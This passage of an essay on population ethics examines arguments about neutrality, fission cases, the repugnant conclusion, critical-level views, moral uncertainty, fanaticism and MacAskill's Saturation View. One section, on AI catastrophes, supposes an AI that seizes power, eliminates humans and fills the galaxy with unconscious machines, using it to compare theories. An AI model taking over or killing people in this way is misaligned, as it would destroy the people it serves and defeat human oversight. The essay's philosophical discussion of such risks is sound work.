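MacAskill's best-known argument against neutrality concerns a couple thinking of having a child. Wolfendale (2022) summarises it in *practical reasoning* and considers it a bad argument. The mother has a temporary vitamin deficiency, so a child she conceives now will suffer from migraines. If she waits, she will have a different child without them. If creating either child is neutral, then having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having no child, and so is having the healthy child. The two options are therefore equally good. But waiting is clearly better, so MacAskill concludes that neutrality is false.

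This argument refutes neutrality only if "neutral" means "exactly as good as having no child". Someone can instead hold that having either child is neither better nor worse than having none, but not exactly as good either. Other choices seem to work like this. A career as a teacher may be neither better nor worse than one as a painter, and a slightly higher salary for the teacher might not make teaching the better choice, even though it makes teaching better than it was. Likewise, having the healthy child can be better than having the child with migraines without being better than having no child.

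The argument is also compatible with an asymmetry about what people may do. Thomas distinguishes wide theories, which match up different possible people and compare their lives, from narrow theories, which count only gains and losses to the same individual. On a wide theory, the couple may have no child, but if they have one, they should have the healthy one. On a narrow theory, they may have either, which MacAskill finds unacceptable. His argument therefore refutes neutrality as exact equality and counts against narrow theories, but it does not rule out a wide asymmetry.

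Some philosophers still defend a form of neutrality. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, proposes a restricted version on which human extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse. On this view, what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist.

Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, complains that MacAskill dismisses neutrality too quickly. MacAskill compares people distant in time with people distant in space, but Plant points out that strangers on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, whereas most far-future people are only hypothetical. Plant finds it unclear how anyone could benefit or harm a hypothetical person. However, a miserable child not yet conceived is as hypothetical as a happy one. Plant's point might support ignoring both, but it doesn't explain why we should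 count only the miserable child.

### Thornley's fission problem

Thornley argues against person-affecting views with a version of a thought experiment by Parfit. Anna can live an ordinary life with a wellbeing of 80, or surgeons can divide her brain and put each half into a replica of her body. If they do, she would have a wellbeing of 70 before the operation, and the resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would have 100 each afterwards. Both would inherit her memories and personality, and her consciousness would continue in each of them.

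Parfit argued that such a division contains everything that matters in survival. If only Lefty lived, Anna would have what she wants from surviving, and it is hard to see how Righty's living too could take that away. So the operation seems good for Anna. Thornley asks whether Lefty and Righty are new people. If they are, hard views require that Anna not be divided, because she gets 80 units if she stays undivided and only 70 if she divides. That is a strange result for views that are supposed to be based on what is good for existing people.

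If Lefty and Righty are not new people, Anna benefits from dividing into happy successors, and person-affecting views can make the same kind of demands as the total view. Thornley imagines that humans reproduce by dividing, and that a future with 10¹⁷ wonderful lives is possible. Person-affecting views that add up wellbeing and maximise its expected value would then require everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living for an eight-in-ten-million chance of securing that future. Avoiding such sacrifices was one of the main attractions of person-affecting views.

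Counting each successor at half weight does not help. Suppose that Anna would have 80 units in total if she stayed undivided. If she divides, she has 10 units beforehand, and Lefty and Righty have 60 each afterwards. With half weights, dividing is worth 70, so Anna should stay undivided. But a division that gave Lefty 90 and Righty 10 would seem better for her than staying undivided, since her 10 units and Lefty's 90 come to 100. Giving both successors 60 seems better still, because it is more equal and has a higher total.

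The dilemma depends on Parfit's account of survival and on how much we trust our judgements about people who divide like amoebae. Thornley finds the sacrifice for successors about as implausible as the same sacrifice for ordinary descendants. Someone could disagree because Anna's successors, unlike ordinary descendants, continue her own life.

### AI catastrophes without totalism

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that on a person-affecting approach extinction is in itself "at worst neutral", because nobody exists who is worse off as a result. They reply that some AI catastrophes would leave a large population. Work on AI safety and policy could then improve lives that will exist either way, and most views in population ethics would consider this good even if the future were likely to contain more misery than happiness.

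Thomas's theories give them some support. He compares doing nothing with two improvements that cost present people the same and add the same expected wellbeing. One removes a small risk of extinction, and the other removes an equal risk of a drab future, in which as many people live as in a great future but their lives are barely worth living on average. The hard theories require us to prevent the drab future, and the soft ones permit either improvement. None of them requires us to reduce the risk of extinction, and the hard theories would forbid it if the only alternative were to do nothing. These verdicts assume that the drab future includes some miserable lives, and that their misery exceeds the cost to present people.

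Whether the reply works for AI depends on who would exist after a takeover. A dictator who used AI to entrench his rule might want many human followers. An AI that seized power for itself might eliminate humans and build a vast workforce of other AIs. Greaves and MacAskill think there are good reasons to expect these AIs to have moral status, but a takeover might also leave no beings that can feel anything.

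Suppose that without a takeover a thousand future beings would each have a wellbeing of 80. The table shows how much worse four takeovers would be, leaving aside everyone alive now and assuming that the takeover changes who exists later. Under the wide asymmetry, each member of the smaller population is matched with a member of the larger one, and happy lives without a match do not count.

| The takeover leaves | Loss on the total view | Loss on a wide asymmetry | Loss on a narrow asymmetry |
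|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 beings at −10 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 beings at 10 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 0 |
| 100 beings at 10 | 79,000 | 7,000 | 0 |
| No sentient beings | 80,000 | 0 | 0 |

Under the wide asymmetry, the loss shrinks as the takeover leaves fewer beings, and disappears if it leaves none. An AI that killed everyone and filled the galaxy with unconscious machines would be no worse for the future than ordinary extinction. So the argument works only if sentient beings, human or artificial, exist whether or not the takeover happens.

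The case for preventing an AI takeover also needs a wide theory, unless the takeover creates misery. Plant notes that policies today change who will be born, so we cannot make the far future better for anyone in particular. On a narrow theory, there is therefore nothing to regret in a takeover that replaces excellent lives with mediocre ones. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow approaches as implausible for this reason.

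### Collapse, the past and people alive now

In *Population ethics and existential risk*, an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) finds person-affecting views appealing in some cases but argues that they often have counterintuitive implications, particularly about avoiding lives with negative wellbeing. He concludes that preventing extinction is imperative even when we take into account theories that give it no weight.

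In the main text, Ord argues that all but the most implausible views would still care about saving future generations from other existential catastrophes, such as an irrevocable collapse of civilisation. Since most threats of extinction also threaten such a collapse, he sees little practical difference. Michael Aird, in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, gives three reasons to doubt this:

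- The stakes would be much smaller. They would include only the difference in quality of life for people who exist either way, so more predictable work, such as improving animal welfare, might take priority.
- Survivors of a collapse might still have lives worth living. Someone who accepts the asymmetry might then see no loss in their existence.
- A collapse might not last. Aird thinks that within thousands of years humanity would probably either recover or die out.

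Aird prioritises existential risk and finds something like the total view very plausible, so he objects to Ord's argument, not its conclusion. His second point is weaker against wide theories, which can compare the survivors with the happier people who would otherwise have lived. But it shows that Ord's argument needs more than a general concern for future generations.

Ord also gives reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on how many people could live after us. One is that extinction would leave our debt to past generations unpaid, which someone who accepts the asymmetry can regret. But nobody has shown how important repaying that debt is compared with saving children from malaria. Thomas allows that humanity's survival might matter apart from anyone's wellbeing, though not enough to justify anything like the sacrifices the total view would require.

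The deaths of people alive now are easier to count. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, spending a billion dollars on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the money saves 80,000 lives in expectation, or 0.008 per $100, about a third as many as bednets save. Using Ord's one-in-ten estimate of AI risk raises the figure to 0.8 per $100, or 32 times as many as bednets. This comparison still assumes that the money would remove 1% of the risk, and it counts an adult's remaining years as equal to a child's whole life.

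Plant reaches a similar view without using numbers. He argues that people already have reason to care about AI, pandemics and war, and that advanced AI seemed a very present concern after GPT-4 was released in 2023. But if only present lives count, AI safety work does more good than bednets only when the risk this century is high enough, whereas on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of future lives, even a minute risk would be enough.

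## Do they accept the repugnant conclusion?

A longtermist who counts happy future lives as a gain has to decide whether enough of them could make up for a low quality of life. The total view implies that they always could, and this implication is called the repugnant conclusion. MacAskill is inclined to accept it. Beckstead argues that his assumptions do not require it. Greaves and Ord have studied how to act without settling the question.

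### Two steps from a happy world

Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because a short argument reaches it without adding up anyone's wellbeing.

In the first of three worlds, 10 billion people have a wellbeing of 100. In the second, the same people are at 101, and there are another 1,000 billion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. The second world seems better than the first, because the original people are better off and the new ones have lives worth having. In the third, all 1,010 billion people are at 2. The third world seems better than the second, because although the original people lose a great deal, average wellbeing rises slightly, from 1.99 to 2, and the inequality disappears. If both judgements are right, the third world is better than the first, even though every life in it is barely worth living. Adding more people at a lower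 level in the second world would bring wellbeing in the third as close to zero as we like.

The argument has three premises, which appear under these names in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper by MacAskill:

- **Dominance Addition:** making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make a world worse.
- **Non-Anti-Egalitarianism:** if the same people exist in two worlds, the one with higher average wellbeing and less inequality is better.
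- **Transitivity:** if one world is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is better than the third.

Anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion has to give up at least one of them. Philosophers call this conflict the Mere Addition Paradox.

### MacAskill's acceptance

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls the premises "close to indisputable". A year earlier, he and 28 other philosophers, including Beckstead, Greaves and Ord, had signed a joint statement whose first author was Stéphane Zuber. They argued that avoiding the repugnant conclusion should no longer be the central goal of population ethics, and that a theory which implies it may still be acceptable. Someone could sign this while believing the conclusion is false, if the alternatives seemed no better. Plant worries that MacAskill's mention of the statement could suggest a grudging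 consensus for the total view, which many philosophers still reject outright.

Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, objects that the paradox is a problem because its premises are strong, so their strength cannot also be a reason to accept the conclusion. This is partly right, because when plausible premises lead to an implausible conclusion, logic alone does not tell us whether to reject a premise or accept the conclusion. But MacAskill can also point to impossibility theorems showing that every theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion has some other counterintuitive implication.

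Hyde also says that MacAskill accepts an applied version of the repugnant conclusion when he writes that a civilisation that lasts twice as long or is twice as large is twice as good. That seems hasty, because doubling a civilisation without changing the quality of its lives does not trade quality for quantity. Some theories that reject the repugnant conclusion also imply that the larger civilisation would be twice as good.

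### Beckstead's ways out

Beckstead adds up the value of periods of history, so his assumptions might seem to lead to the repugnant conclusion. If a mediocre century has some value, and its contribution to the total doesn't depend on other centuries, then enough mediocre centuries should outweigh a few excellent ones.

Beckstead replies that this does not follow. A mediocre century might make history worse, even if everyone in it has a life worth living. Or it might make history better, but no number of mediocre centuries could add up to the value of an excellent one. According to Beckstead, Parfit defended a related idea in unpublished work. A series of small reductions in quality can turn excellent lives into mediocre ones, but at some point a small reduction makes an enormous difference to value.

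Beckstead's assumptions rule out only one way of avoiding the repugnant conclusion, the view that extra good periods count for less and less. He admits that the other ways have implausible implications, and would divide his confidence among the possible solutions, one of which is to accept the conclusion. He also notes that a strict person-affecting view doesn't help, because if nobody in either population exists yet, it gives us no reason to prefer a small population with excellent lives to a vast one with lives barely worth living.

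### A critical level above zero

Critical-level views provide one of Beckstead's escapes. On these views, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds a set level, α:

V = (w₁ − α) + (w₂ − α) + … + (w_N − α)

The total view is the special case in which α is zero. The table shows the value, in billions, of each world in the derivation at three critical levels.

| World | Total view (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 5 |
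|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 | 990 | 950 |
| 10 billion at 101 and 1,000 billion at 1 | 2,010 | 1,000 | −3,040 |
| 1,010 billion people at 2 | 2,020 | 1,010 | −3,030 |

With a critical level of 5, the argument fails at its first step, because adding 1,000 billion people with a welfare level of 1 makes the world much worse. A critical level of 1 leaves the ranking unchanged. But whatever the critical level, a large enough population with lives slightly above it is better than any given population with excellent lives.

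The main problem with a positive critical level is that creating someone whose life is worth living can be bad. If the critical level α is 5, adding one person with a miserable life at −50 lowers the value of the world by 55, while adding fourteen people at 1 lowers it by 56. So it would be worse to create fourteen people who are glad to be alive than one who is in misery. Raising the critical level makes the repugnant conclusion easier to avoid but makes this problem worse.

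Plant reports that MacAskill is uncertain about population ethics and so adopts a "low but positive critical level" in practice. This level makes little difference to the case for preventing extinction if future lives are good. At an average wellbeing of 80, a critical level of 5 removes only a sixteenth of their value. But if the average were 4, each additional generation would make things worse. A longtermist who sets a high critical level therefore needs to be more optimistic about the quality of future lives.

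### Acting under moral uncertainty

In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord examine a method that treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. It ranks options by their average value across moral theories, weighting each theory by how likely we think it is to be true. If someone has 40% confidence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level view, the two together have the same effect as 50% confidence in a critical-level view whose critical level is one fifth as high. This kind of averaging is one way to arrive at a low but positive critical level like MacAskill's.

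The large number of possible future people can give the total view far more influence than our confidence in it would suggest. In one of Greaves and Ord's examples, humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. On a person-affecting view, this is a loss equivalent to 7 million lifetimes. On the total view, it saves 700 million future lives in expectation, for a net gain of 693 million.

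Take someone who is 95% confident in the person-affecting view and only 5% confident in the total view. The expected value of the sacrifice, in millions of lifetimes, is

0.05 × 693 − 0.95 × 7 = 28

This person should therefore make the sacrifice, even though they are almost sure that it does more harm than good. A larger future population would increase the gain on the total view without changing the loss on the person-affecting view. Greaves and Ord show that total and critical-level views similarly outweigh average utilitarianism and several other rivals when enough future lives are at stake.

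The example assumes that both theories assign equal value to a benefit for someone who already exists. Some other ways of putting theories on a common scale aim to give each theory equal influence on the decision. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that the total view then has a much harder time dominating, and may not dominate in realistic cases.

A more basic objection is that the method lets improbable theories determine our choices. Even with one-in-a-billion confidence in the total view, and none in other critical-level views, we would have to choose a large enough population with lives barely worth living over any population with excellent lives. Greaves and Ord compare this with having a tiny credence in the theory that setting cats on fire is extremely good. That theory should not determine what we do, however much value it assigns to burning cats.

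Greaves and Ord reply that decisions about extinction are more like buying home insurance, which is sensible even if the chance of making a claim is well below 1%. Given the state of the debate, they think an honest enquirer should have at least about 1% confidence in total or critical-level views. This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of case differently, but it leaves open where to draw the line between them. Greaves and Ord allow that it would not be unreasonable to reject the whole method because of its results.

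### Tiny chances of enormous value

Hyde thinks longtermism is even worse than the repugnant conclusion, because the huge population at least exists there, whereas longtermists would sacrifice present happiness for only a chance of one. This is the problem of fanaticism, a second drawback of putting no upper limit on value.

Beckstead illustrates the problem with a deathbed bargain. A dying person has a ticket that will almost certainly provide another year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a slightly lower chance that the ticket works, and keeps repeating the offer. Suppose each trade reduces the chance by a thousandth of its current value. Every trade looks excellent, but after 10,000 of them the chance has fallen to about one in 22,000, and the person will almost certainly die at once.

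Beckstead calls a rule "timid" if it would have us turn down at least one of these trades, and "reckless" if it would have us accept them all. The only other option is to give up transitivity. If we maximise expected value and there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be, we are reckless. That applies to the total view, critical-level views and Period Independence. Later writers call recklessness "fanaticism". Beckstead reserves that word for preferring any chance of an infinite good to any finite good, and he shows that reckless people are committed to this if they think infinite goods are better than finite ones. They should then give up any finite good to pursue infinite value, unless they are certain that infinite value is impossible.

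Timid rules avoid this by setting limits on value, but a limit on how bad things can get has disturbing results. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, 10 trillion people will suffer for a year, and if it lands tails, one person will have an enjoyable day. We can change the bet so that heads makes 10⁸⁰ people suffer and tails provides two enjoyable days. If the suffering of 10 trillion people is already close to the limit of badness, the extra suffering hardly counts, and under a timid rule we should change the bet.

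Beckstead has no solution, but he suggests that we keep using our inconsistent principles "tastefully", relying on each where its consequences are plausible. His answer is candid, but it gives a critic of longtermism little reason to accept expected value reasoning in the cases that matter most.

Greaves and MacAskill discuss fanaticism in section 8 of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They consider it one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, and think the question is still open because research on non-fanatical decision theories is at an early stage. But early results suggest to them that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism may be too great. They also doubt that the probabilities in their argument are small enough for fanaticism to be a problem. People don't usually consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and they estimate that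 $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. They are less sure about individuals, since a $10,000 donation would have only a one-in-ten-billion chance.

Their reply is strongest when it uses their lowest estimate of future lives, because the larger estimates depend on further unlikely events. If humanity has a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way, the chance that the $1 billion determines whether the galaxy is settled is about one in a billion.

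### The Saturation View

In April 2026 MacAskill proposed the Saturation View, a theory that would avoid both the repugnant conclusion and fanaticism. It came out of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. MacAskill does not claim that people should believe it outright, and he expects the draft to contain errors.

MacAskill begins with a different objection to the total view. If a future civilisation could create digital minds, the total view implies that the best use of its resources would be to find the mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources and copy it as many times as possible. He thinks a future with a wide range of excellent lives would be better, even if its total wellbeing were somewhat lower.

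The Saturation View is built around a map of all possible kinds of experience, with similar kinds close together. A good experience adds value at its own place on the map and at places nearby. But the more wellbeing there already is at a place, the less value a further experience adds there, and the value of each place has an upper limit. In the simplified version in the Forethought draft, the map has nine places of equal importance, and x units of wellbeing at a place are worth

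x / (x + 1)

So 3 units are worth 0.75, and 6 units are worth about 0.86. Leaving aside the effect on neighbouring places, 3 units at each of two places are worth 1.5, far more than 6 units at one place.

To avoid the repugnant conclusion, MacAskill assumes that barely good experiences can fill only a small part of the map. In the simplified version, they can fill only one of nine places, so no number of them is worth more than 1, while a varied population with excellent experiences can be worth almost 9. The step in the derivation that gives everyone a wellbeing of 2 would replace a rich variety of experiences with a narrow range of dull ones. MacAskill accepts Dominance Addition and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism only when variety stays the same.

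He defends the assumption about barely good experiences partly by pointing out that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, may never be only barely good. But he also says that we can choose the structure of the map to fit our moral judgements, including the judgement that the repugnant conclusion is repugnant. Used this way, the view gives people who already reject the conclusion a consistent alternative, but it gives others no reason to reject the conclusion.

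MacAskill also prefers to apply the view to experiences instead of whole lives. This reintroduces a version of the repugnant conclusion, about people whose lives contain a great deal of joy and almost as much suffering, but he does not find that version repugnant.

The view avoids fanaticism because the whole map has a maximum value. If a guaranteed outcome is worth 6 and the maximum is 9, a gamble that yields nothing if it fails is better only if its chance of success is more than two-thirds, however large the prize.

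However, the view has a version of Beckstead's problem with timid rules. By default, MacAskill treats suffering the same way as happiness, so additional suffering matters less and less when there is already a great deal of the same kind. In some situations, adding any amount of suffering along with one barely good life would then be better than doing nothing. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers negative value the strongest argument against his view. If he let suffering add up without limit, the view would become fanatical again, because tiny chances of enormous suffering would override other concerns.

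The implications for extinction have to be inferred. MacAskill supposes that it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience to come close to the maximum. Humanity has presumably realized very few of these so far, so extinction would still prevent most of the value we might have added. MacAskill also expects his view to approximate the total view until the number of very similar experiences becomes huge, so losing that future value would still be far worse than the deaths themselves. But we could no longer assume that a future with a trillion times as many people is a trillion times as valuable. What survival leads to would also matter more, because a galaxy full of copies of one blissful mind would be worth only a small fraction of the maximum.

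### Our Surprising History

Beckstead's asteroid-defence case, Our Surprising History, is a good test of the Saturation View. He uses it against any theory on which each additional good period counts for less than the last, because on such a theory discovering a happy ancient civilisation could make protecting the future much less important.

On the Saturation View, the answer depends on how similar the ancient people's experiences were to ours. If their experiences were very different, they fill another part of the map, and the defence is worth as much as before. The discovery also makes little difference if their experiences were similar but too few to bring our part of the map near its limit.

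The problem arises if the ancient people had our kinds of experience in enormous numbers. Suppose the defence would add 3 units of wellbeing at a place on the simplified map. The gain is 0.75 if the place is empty, but only about 0.02 if the ancient civilisation has already put 9 units there. In that case, the discovery removes 97% of the value of saving the future.

MacAskill addresses a similar objection about ancient Egypt. He thinks it would be natural to prefer creating some new form of life if trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed. That is plausible when the alternative is something new, but the leaders in Beckstead's case are choosing between our descendants and nobody. It is much harder to believe that distant replicas make that choice almost unimportant.

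The size of the universe raises a more realistic version of the same problem. Beckstead notes that most astrophysicists think the universe is infinite, which would probably mean that it contains infinitely many civilisations. Forethought's draft acknowledges that the whole map may then already be full. If so, human survival would add no value on the simplest version of the view. MacAskill leans towards a more complicated version, on which additional good experiences still make an infinitesimal improvement. Survival would then be better than extinction, other things equal, but any ordinary difference in value would outweigh that improvement. The case for preventing extinction would then depend on the possibility that the universe is finite, or that human descendants could have experiences that nobody elsewhere has had.
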